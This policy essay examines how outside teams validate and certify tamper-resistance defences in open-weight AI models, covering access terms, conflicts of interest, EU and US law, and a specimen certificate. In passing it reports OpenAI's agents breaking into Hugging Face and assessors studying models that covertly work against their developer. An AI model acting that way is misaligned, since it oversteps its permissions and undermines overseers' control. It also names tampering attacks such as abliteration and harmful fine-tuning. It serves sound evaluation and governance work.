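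Self-reported results can hold up. The resistance to 10,000 steps in *Deep Ignorance* is its makers' own finding, and Glarou and Jaggi later agreed that filtering is harder to undo than unlearning. (Stephen Casper co-wrote *Deep Ignorance*, and also one of the outside tests behind the several-hundred-step figure, so he has a professional stake in both sides of this comparison.)

### What an outside team needs

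| Requirement | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|
| The final weights before release | The team may test one model while the developer publishes another. |
| The undefended version | The team cannot tell a strong defence from a broken attack, or measure how much usefulness the defence costs. |
| The defence's code and training attacks | The team cannot tell which of its attacks the designers had already trained against. |
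| Time | The team stops early and reports a stronger defence than the model has. |
| Computation | The test covers a poorer attacker than the one in the claim. |
| Legal protection | The developer can treat a successful attack as a breach of its terms. |
| The right to publish a failure | Readers see only the passes. |

Someone testing tamper resistance has to change the model's weights and inspect its internal states, which they cannot do through an API. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accordingly calls for audits with full access to both. OpenAI gave METR a "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol as well as the final one, which resembles supplying an undefended version, but METR could only send requests to the two models.

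The team should also get a near-final version earlier. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for safety risks, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of only the final version come too late to catch problems that arise during development. The paper is about closed models and the danger of systems misbehaving inside the company that builds them, but its point about timing also applies to defended models. If the outside team finds in the last week that a data filter failed, the developer has to retrain the model or drop the claim, and it will be under pressure to do neither. The team can do most of its work on the near-final version, then repeat the strongest attacks on the final weights and record the hash of those weights.

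Short visits limit how thoroughly validators can investigate. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two METR staff members and a researcher from another non-profit investigated at OpenAI's offices. They initially had two days, and later visits brought the total to six. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers. The claim for the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model allows the attacker four weeks, so a team with two weeks could match the attacker's effort only by using more people.

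The validation team's right to publish matters most when a defence fails. Suppose ten developers commission tests, eight of the defences fail, and each developer can veto publication. Readers might then see only the two passes and conclude that these defences usually work. The team can still leave out details that would let someone copy the attack, and it can give the developer time to respond, provided it does so before the weights are public.

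### Why access after release is too late

Anyone can test a model without asking once its weights are public, but the results arrive too late to inform the decision to release it, so validation still needs to be arranged beforehand. TAR's first paper appeared on 1 August 2024, and Qi and colleagues published their reruns on 10 December. If a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b, which has 3 million downloads a month, had relied on such a defence, people would have downloaded it about 12 million times in between. The prospect of outside tests does give developers a reason to be careful about what they claim, and late results can still help an operator choose a model or a developer improve the next one.

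SaferAI tested Z.AI's GLM-5.2 as an outsider, using only a public interface, and the model refused none of the hazardous tasks. This was enough to show that the service had no working refusals for those tasks and, if the interface served the published weights, that the downloadable model had none either. Refusals would have been much harder to interpret, because they may come from a filter on the provider's servers rather than from the model. The test also could not have shown that any refusals would survive tampering.

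Z.AI handled the next model, GLM-5.3, differently, releasing it in stages. It cites dual-use risks as the reason in the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which it wrote with Concordia AI. Vetted security partners first evaluated the model in controlled settings. Z.AI then widened access and added an API, and it published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations and release preparations.

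This order is right because the partners could have found a fault while Z.AI could still withhold the weights. It is also evidence that a commercial developer of open-weight models can accommodate outside testing. However, the framework does not name the partners, report their findings, or specify whether they could modify the weights, publish a failure or delay the release. Without those details, readers cannot tell how independent the partners were. Z.AI could settle much of this by publishing the terms of access, even if the partners' reports had to stay confidential.

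### OpenAI's four assessors

The most detailed public terms for outside access come from OpenAI, a closed developer. In September 2026 Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. None of the four is testing tamper resistance, but the agreements deal with problems that any validator working inside a developer would face.

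| Assessor | What it examines | Terms that affect its independence |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed run and access |
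| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | OpenAI approves the staff and decides on requests for more access |
| Goodfire | The model's internal workings during training | The main audience is OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its assessment in the most detail. For six weeks, Transluce staff will work at OpenAI with a handful of models, selected internal tests and many records of earlier runs. Transluce will report publicly which access requests OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact confidential information, but Transluce can disclose whether the redactions meaningfully affected the conclusions. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report.

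Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that worked at OpenAI for four months and had a similar right to explain the conditions and limits of its work. This right places little burden on the developer and would improve any validation report. For instance, if a developer refuses to supply the undefended version of its model, the validator should tell readers so.

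Under its terms, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This restriction would be a serious problem for an open-weight model, which is internal until its release. A validator bound by it could warn the public that a defence had failed only after the weights were out. Transluce's report to the board committee suggests a partial solution. A validator could send its findings to people who can stop the release and who do not answer to the team that built the model.

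Critics say the agreements fall well short of employee-like access, and Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, tells NPR that only two of the assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replies in the same report that no standards exist yet for such assessments, which it expects to deepen, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, objects that the company has the final say on much of what the assessors investigate.

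Conversations with staff matter because they reveal what an outsider would not think to ask for. Apollo, quoted in thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, says it cannot publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. thezvi also notes that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers closely involved with METR's Hugging Face report, ostensibly for improperly sharing information with outside collaborators. Whether or not the firings were justified, they could make other employees reluctant to talk. Legal protection in a validation agreement should therefore cover the developer's staff as well as the testers.

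A validator of a defended model could do without the developer's internal messages if it had the training code, the data description and the results of earlier attacks. But it would need to take a copy of the weights and modify it freely, which OpenAI's assessors have no announced right to do. Working on the developer's premises would reduce the risk of a leak, but the validator would have to run every attack on machines that the developer controls and can monitor.

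### Conflicts of interest and the price of removing them

An evaluator that depends on developers' fees has a reason not to upset them. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing and provides equipment and a workspace. If an evaluator refuses fees, someone else has to pay its staff, and one that relies on donations can test only as many models as its donors will fund. A developer could instead pay the whole fee into a neutral account before testing begins, on the condition that the evaluator receives it whatever the result. But the developer then has little recourse if the work is poor. The fee need not be large. The invented results table for the 8-billion-parameter model lists 481 card-hours and 126 staff-hours, which would cost about $20,000 at $3 per card-hour and an assumed $150 per staff-hour.

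Unless a law requires an audit, the developer also chooses who carries it out, so it can hire several evaluators and publish only the most favourable report. If three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a serious flaw, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 66% chance that at least one will miss it and give the developer a false pass to publish. Announcing every engagement before it starts would expose this practice, but it would also reveal an upcoming model to competitors. A stronger remedy is to let someone else appoint the evaluator, though that takes longer and the appointed team may know less about the defence. The developer should keep a veto on narrow grounds, such as security or a conflict of interest, and give its reasons in writing.

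Shared benchmarks are a less obvious conflict. If an outside team uses the developer's test questions, judge and attacks, it will probably repeat the developer's mistakes. Anyone who reused RepNoise's test, for example, would have inherited the overlap between its questions and the training data. A private set of requests and attacks avoids this, but readers cannot check whether it is fair, and the team has to replace it once developers have seen it. Good questions, like WMDP's, are also expensive to write. Private tests can't replace common ones either. Casper and colleagues warn that the lack of common tampering tests encourages developers to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. The team should run both kinds of test and publish each private set after retiring it.

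The hope of further work can influence even an evaluator that takes no money. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a longer assessment with broader access in early 2027, but have not settled the details. METR's second assessment also depends on agreeing its scope with OpenAI. Either evaluator could lose that work by publishing a harsh report. Goodfire's position is more awkward. thezvi cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A company that a developer has tried to buy, and might try to buy again, is a poor choice to certify that developer's model, even if its research is good.

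Developers can limit this pressure by changing evaluators after a fixed number of releases, or by committing to the next engagement before they know the result of the current one. OpenAI's protocols also provide for conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Rotation is difficult because few teams can do this work and each new one has to learn how the defence operates. Apollo had stress-tested OpenAI's training methods in several projects before its pilot began, and that experience should help it find faults a newcomer would miss. A developer could keep the experienced team and add a second one with no history at the company, which would roughly double the cost. If the two teams disagree about whether the defence holds, the developer should publish both reports and wait to release the weights until someone has explained the difference.

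## Who should certify a defended model and what a certificate can say

A bank or a hosting site may have nobody who can judge validation reports, even when two independent teams agree that a defence holds. A certificate gives such readers a usable conclusion in the form of a formal statement that a named model meets a stated requirement, signed by a body accountable for it. By December 2026 neither the European Union nor California required a certificate for an open-weight model, but California had just passed two laws about the outside bodies that might issue them.

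### Testing, auditing, accrediting and certifying

People use "certification" loosely for four different jobs. Testers attack the model and record the results. An auditor checks that the testers did what they reported and that the developer followed its own rules. An accreditor checks that the auditor is competent and has no stake in the outcome. A certifier compares the evidence with the requirement and signs the certificate.

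The testers report that their strongest attack got the hypothetical 8-billion-parameter model to fulfil 8% of harmful cyber requests. The auditor confirms that the testers attacked the right file and reported every successful run. The accreditor has already checked that the auditor's staff can fine-tune a model themselves. The certifier compares the 8% with the claimed limit of 10% and signs a statement that it may later have to defend in court.

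One organisation can do several of these jobs, but if a tester certifies its own work, nobody else checks it for mistakes. Somebody also has to set the safety threshold a model must meet. *Beyond the Binary* assigns that job to AI safety institutes, technical experts and international bodies, and enforcement to governments. Under this division, a certifier cannot lower the threshold when a client's model fails to meet it.

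California's new laws are mostly about who may audit AI. According to CIO Dive, AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. SB 813 covers "independent verification organizations". A California Assembly analysis, written before the bill's final passage, defines these as auditors that a state agency has designated for their demonstrated expertise. Designation should therefore be better evidence of expertise than registration. Even so, a firm with long experience of auditing recruitment software may never have attacked a defended model.

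### Six possible certifiers

| Candidate | Competence | Access | Independence | Power to stop a release | Liability | Reach across borders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Knows the defence best | Full | None | Full, until it publishes | For its own claims | Wherever it publishes |
| Private auditor | Varies | Whatever the contract allows | Weaker if the developer pays | None, unless a contract or law grants it | Often limited by contract | Wherever developers hire it |
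| Government institute | Good if well funded | By agreement, unless a law compels it | From developers, less so from politicians | Usually none | Rare | Mostly national |
| Regulator | Often has to hire testers | Can compel it | From developers, if lobbying fails | Yes, if the law grants it | Courts can review its decisions | Developers active in its territory |
| Hosting platform | Limited | Uploaded weights only | Gains from popular models | On its own site only | Depends on local law | Worldwide, for its own copies |
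| Deploying organisation | Knows its own use | Published weights and its own system | From the developer, but wants to launch | None, though it can stop its own service | To its customers | Its own operations |

The developer can stop a release but lacks the independence to certify it. Private auditors have that independence but no power to stop a release. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) points out that AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

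Government institutes differ greatly in strength. The American one, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Associated Press reports that in November 2026 it had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the AP that the center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A certificate from such a body would be independent of the developer but could depend on what the White House wanted.

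A certifier's reach across borders matters more for open weights than for hosted services, because downloaded weights work equally well in any country. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* calls Chinese laboratories the global default for open-weight AI, and an American auditor cannot make them hand over an undefended model. Buyers have some influence, however. The proposed China FIREWALL Act, described in MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, would bar Chinese open-weight models from US government devices. Requiring government buyers to accept only certified models would put similar pressure on developers everywhere, and would also exclude badly defended American models.

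Liability gives a certifier a reason to be careful, and its client cannot negotiate that reason away. An early version of SB 813 would have given civil immunity for harms caused by a model that a private body had certified, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee (2025). People harmed by a flaw the certifier missed would have lost their claim against the developer. Current tests of defences are too unreliable to justify that immunity.

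No candidate certifier does well on every criterion. For a weight release, the best combination is probably a private team that tests the model, a public body that accredits the team, and a regulator that can stop publication. For production, the deploying organisation is the natural certifier because it controls the system and answers to the people who use it, though a hospital or bank should also have outsiders test the system.

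### What the law requires

| Measure, as of December 2026 | Does it reach open-weight developers? | Does it require tests under tampering? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with the main safety duties reserved for models with "systemic risk" | It requires adversarial testing of those models but does not specify attacks |
| EU code of practice | Those that sign it | It asks for robustness to attacks such as fine-tuning but sets no test |
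| California SB 813 | Only if they volunteer | No |
| California AB 1405 | Only through the auditors they hire | No |
| US government testing programme | No | No |
| White House accord | Its signatories, which include Meta and Nvidia | No |

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Article 53 exempts developers that publish their weights under a free and open-source licence from some documentation duties, but not for models above this threshold. For those models, Article 55 also requires the developer to evaluate the model, conduct and document adversarial testing, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. These duties apply to any company that places the model on the EU market, wherever it is based.

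A standard rule of thumb puts the training computation at six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. If the developer of the 8-billion-parameter model trained it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³

or about 7% of the threshold. The Act would therefore not require its developer to run any adversarial tests unless the European Commission designated the model as one with systemic risk. A model with 400 billion parameters and the same training data would be well over the line.

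The code of practice, finished in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter asks signatories to implement safeguards that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks, and to consider how they will release the model. This comes closer to a tampering requirement than anything in the American measures, but it lets the developer choose the attacks and the attacker's budget. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, with exceptions such as models similar to ones already shown to be safe. *Beyond the Binary* explains that, because open-weight models are hard to monitor after release, the code encourages developers to concentrate on safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users.

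European rules do less to restrain people who remove safeguards. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model generally takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. Abliteration uses almost none, so someone who publishes a copy without safeguards will normally not take on those duties. The Commission can ask the original developer to withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for failing to comply, but a recall would reach only the copies that the developer and cooperative websites control. The Act also provides no certificate for general-purpose models, although independent bodies issue certificates for some high-risk AI systems.

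California's SB 813 and AB 1405 both became law on 9 September 2026 (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026; CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). The Office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes it as a voluntary framework that takes effect on 1 January. The Assembly analysis lists two kinds of audit under the bill, one for compliance with state law and one against an "advanced safety standard". A good tampering test could become such a standard, which makes SB 813 the most likely route to an official American certificate for a defended model. Illinois's SB 315 may also apply to developers with customers in that state.

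Congress could override some of this. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, as introduced, would have stopped states from adding obligations on third-party audits. An outline that Representative Lori Trahan published on 19 November would keep state laws more protective than the federal one.

### The US decision not to test open weights

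On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on the security of advanced AI. According to MeriTalk, the order directs agencies to design a framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order ruled out mandatory licensing.

Reuters' *Trump advisers tell AI firms they will not safety-test open-weight models* (2026) cites two people as saying that the administration told leading AI companies on 4 August that it would not safety-test open-weight models. CNA's longer version of the report adds that White House officials discussed the unpublished rules with staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI. A separate Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, reports that the exemption also covers Chinese models. Neither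 report gives the administration's reason. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross praised open-source AI and said that a regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours.

The exemption leaves out the models for which testing before release matters most, since their developers cannot recall them. Anyone can test open weights after publication without the government's help, but those results come too late to stop a release. Few open-weight developers might have taken part anyway, because the programme was voluntary and aimed at models with sophisticated hacking abilities, but that is hardly a reason to exclude those who volunteer.

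*White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the administration completed the testing framework in August but had still not released it in September. On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which publish open weights, so the accord brings some open-weight developers under outside scrutiny for the first time since the August decision.

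That scrutiny may never include tampering. Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that, under the accord, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether a company's controls, monitoring and detection systems work. Monitoring and detection help little once a model runs on somebody else's computer. The accord does not appoint a common auditor or set a test method. OpenAI says its agreements with four outside assessors support its commitments under the accord (ITPro, *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), but none of the four is testing tamper resistance.

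Officials have since added dates but not methods. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed on 3 December to hire an external auditor by the end of the month, and will aim to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January 2027. Jay Clayton, who chairs the White House's Super Intelligence Force, warned in October that people can use open-source models for "nefarious" purposes. But Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, which reports the remark, mentions no plan to test them. The August exemption therefore appears to stand.

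### Private, public or shared

The accord is the clearest example of private certification, since Trump asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Private certification is fast because a company can hire the few people who know how to attack its model without waiting for a government to recruit them, and the auditors can change their methods when a new attack appears. But the client picks the auditor and decides what to do with the findings. According to the Associated Press, the administration has not said how it will monitor the companies.

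Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that the government should conduct reviews. He says outside testers can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government. Clearances matter when testing whether a model helps with biological weapons, because the best evidence about real attackers may be secret. His American AI Security Act, which he introduced in November with Mike Lawler, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to covered models before release. According to MeriTalk, the agency would have 30 days, with a possible 30 more, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment.

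The bill allows deployment if the government misses its review deadline. This is a reasonable protection against official delay for a hosted model, but with open weights, one understaffed month could lead to a permanent release. A better rule would let the developer offer the model as a hosted service when the deadline passes but require the weights to stay private until the review is complete.

The SAFE AI Act, a draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would embed government evaluators inside AI companies and let the Commerce Secretary block a release. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, consider it the strongest of three comparable bills but note that most of its measures would take 18 months to take effect. A government that certifies models also has to explain its decisions. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated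 Press that the public is not getting such explanations now.

In a shared system, private evaluators do the testing and government holds the authority. McNerney's SB 813 has this structure, and the California Senate Rules Committee (2026) names the organisation Fathom as the bill's source. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would both use independent verification organisations and give the government power to block dangerous models. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* that OpenAI has asked for independent assessment and evaluation gates before deployment. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed a system closer to self-regulation, modelled on the body that oversees American stockbrokers, in which companies would have a significant say over safety reviews.

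Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for mandatory government reviews of both open and closed models. The company has circulated its own shared design in a draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarises. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each developer and report imminent risks within 72 hours. The department could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge that a catastrophe was foreseeable in the near term. A catastrophe here means damage above $1 billion or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

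For a weight release, the judge would have to act before publication, on evidence about what a stripped copy could do. A worst-case capability test is one of the few ways to supply that evidence. The draft might also miss the developers concerned. Anthropic's underlying framework applies only to companies with very large models, and only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. A small firm that fine-tunes and publishes a near-frontier model would be exempt. (Anthropic keeps its own weights private, so it has a commercial interest in rules for open ones, although this gap would favour its smaller open-weight rivals.)

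Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act has a similar gap. It covers a system only if an operator that offers it to others earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, and a model released as a free download may never meet that threshold. Ordering a shutdown would also do little about copies on private computers. Congress seems to be writing most of these bills with hosted services in mind.

The shared approach still looks best for open weights because private teams have the skills and only a government can compel access and stop a release. Its success depends on details such as who appoints the evaluator. The Manhattan Institute, for example, proposes that leading American laboratories release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations, in return for protection from antitrust law when they cooperate on security. Certification would then help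 open models reach the public. But the schedule would put evaluators under pressure to pass each model on time, so they would need the right to delay a release.

### Is it too early to certify?

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed AB 1405 as "premature" when a committee considered an earlier draft. According to Citizen Portal, the Chamber's representative, Laura Bennett, testified that AI auditing lacks objective standards and professional frameworks for judging auditors. She warned that a registry without clear standards would encourage audits of uneven quality and "breed distrust". Businesses have an interest in avoiding audits, but her description fits tamper resistance well, because researchers have not agreed on a test and a change of judge, random seed or attack class can reverse a result.

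Certifiers have no agreed pass mark. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. If each certifier chose its own attacks and pass mark, developers could go to whichever one was easiest to satisfy. Readers might also take any certificate to mean "safe" and be less cautious than they would be without one.

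The head of the Transparency Coalition, who supported AB 1405 at the same hearing, compared AI audits with the audited accounts that businesses rely on. The comparison is only partly helpful because accountants follow shared rules, which Bennett says AI auditors lack. As signed, AB 1405 sets standards for auditors' conduct, but honest and independent auditors can still run a weak test.

A certificate can be true and useful without an accepted test if its claim is narrow enough. For example, it could state that "in December 2026, 20 attempts within this budget got this file to fulfil at most 8% of these requests." Supporting that claim takes only an honest record, whereas certifying that "this model resists tampering" requires agreement about what tampering includes. Readers who think the budget was too small can see its size and discount the result. Developers will advertise their defences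 anyway, so the alternative to a narrow certificate is often a vaguer claim that nobody has checked.

This reply works for certificates that inform people. It is much weaker when a certificate has legal consequences, because the same test must then apply to everyone, whether a regulator requires a certificate for release or a court accepts one as a defence. For now, governments should use these certificates as evidence and should not grant immunity or automatic approval for them. Issuing narrow certificates would also help produce a common test, because certifiers would learn which attacks keep succeeding against models that other certifiers had passed.

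### A specimen certificate

The specimen uses the invented results for the 8-billion-parameter model and its claim about cyber misuse.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Weight release. Not valid for production deployment. |
| File | Version 1.0 of the model, with a SHA-256 hash for each weight file |
| Defence | Refusal training hardened against simulated fine-tuning. Testers switched off the separate guardrail model. |
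| Threat model | One skilled developer who knows how the defence works, has no training in computer security and uses public tools |
| Attacker budget | 500 card-hours, 5,000 training examples, four weeks and 20 attempts |
| Attack suite | Version 1.0, with abliteration and prefilling, harmful fine-tuning, harmless fine-tuning, and combinations. Includes one held-out and one adaptive attack. |
| Runs | 20 attack runs, of which 17 were valid and 3 failed |
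| Result | The strongest attack led the model to fulfil 8% of 300 harmful requests (95% interval 5–12%). The agreed limit of 10% applies to the measured rate. |
| Ability without safeguards | No better at planning a network intrusion than three named open-weight models, as of 1 December 2026 |
| Exclusions | Professional teams, larger budgets, biological and chemical harm, merging, pruning, quantisation, distillation, and use with tools |
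| Responsible parties | Names of the tester, auditor, accreditor and certifier, who paid each of them, and what access the developer refused |
| Dates | Issued 15 December 2026. Expires 15 March 2027. |
| Current status | Address of a public register that lists suspensions and withdrawals |

A compressed or fine-tuned copy has a different hash from the certified file, so its owner cannot claim the certificate for it. The test results still show what attackers can do to the original, because the test involves tampering with it.

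A reader who saw only "passed" would not know that the interval extends above the limit. The certifier should also control the wording of the developer's advertising claim and require it to include the date, the attacker and the harm domain, because "certified tamper-resistant" would be false even for this model.

The row about ability without safeguards should weigh most in a release decision. Without it, the certificate would describe the safeguards but not what the model can do once they are removed. The developer's claim that the model lacks knowledge of pathogens needs a separate certificate, with different tests and perhaps a different tester.

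### Expiry and withdrawal

An expiry date accounts for undiscovered attacks. If each month brings a 10% chance that someone will break the certified claim, the chance that it fails is 27% within three months (1 − 0.9³) and 47% within six. Nobody knows the real rate, but TAR's first published results lasted about four months before outsiders overturned them. The comparison with other models' abilities also goes out of date quickly. Three months is a reasonable initial term for a release certificate, and certifiers could lengthen it for kinds of defence that prove durable.

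If the developer has not published the weights by the certificate's expiry date, it should have the model retested against the latest attacks. If it has published them, hosting sites and operators should stop relying on the old result after that date.

A certifier should also be able to withdraw the certificate early. Anyone who finds a new attack could submit it in confidence. If the evidence looked credible, the certifier would suspend the certificate, then repeat the attack on a file with the same hash and within the stated budget. If the model fulfilled more than 10% of the requests and kept enough general ability, the certifier would withdraw the certificate. An attack that exceeded the budget of 500 card-hours or used merging, which the certificate excludes, would not contradict the certificate. The register should still mention such attacks, since many readers will care more about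 the danger than about the wording of the claim.

Withdrawing a certificate has a drawback, because attackers learn from it that an easier method exists. The notice should give the class of attack and leave out the details.

None of this affects the weights that people already have. The developer can publish a better-defended version, but the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that such updates work only if downstream developers choose to adopt them. An attacker will keep the old version. A licence could require users to delete the model after a withdrawal, but mainly honest users would comply. *Beyond the Binary* cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although their licence prohibited this.

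### Separate certificates for release and production

Separate certificates for release and production would solve part of this problem. Suppose the bank runs its modified copy of the model under a production certificate, and a researcher then finds a cheap fine-tuning attack that makes the model fulfill 80% of harmful requests. The certifier withdraws the release certificate, but the bank's certificate can stand because its customers cannot fine-tune the model. With a single certificate covering both, the bank might have shut down a sound service unnecessarily.

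If the researcher instead finds a jailbreak prompt that gets past the bank's guardrails, the certifier should suspend the production certificate. Here suspension protects people because the bank can take the system offline the same day, change the filter and apply for a new certificate after a retest.

Some services do not fit the division. A cloud company may host an open-weight model and let customers fine-tune it there. Those customers can tamper with the model, as someone who downloads it can, but the company can inspect their training data and close their accounts. A production certificate for such a service would need tampering tests with those controls switched on.

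Issuing two certificates still does nothing about copies that people downloaded before the attack appeared. The certifier can limit that damage only in advance, by making the release certificate depend as little as possible on the defence. It should withhold that certificate whenever the abilities that the model's refusals block are seriously dangerous, even if the model has passed every attack in the suite.
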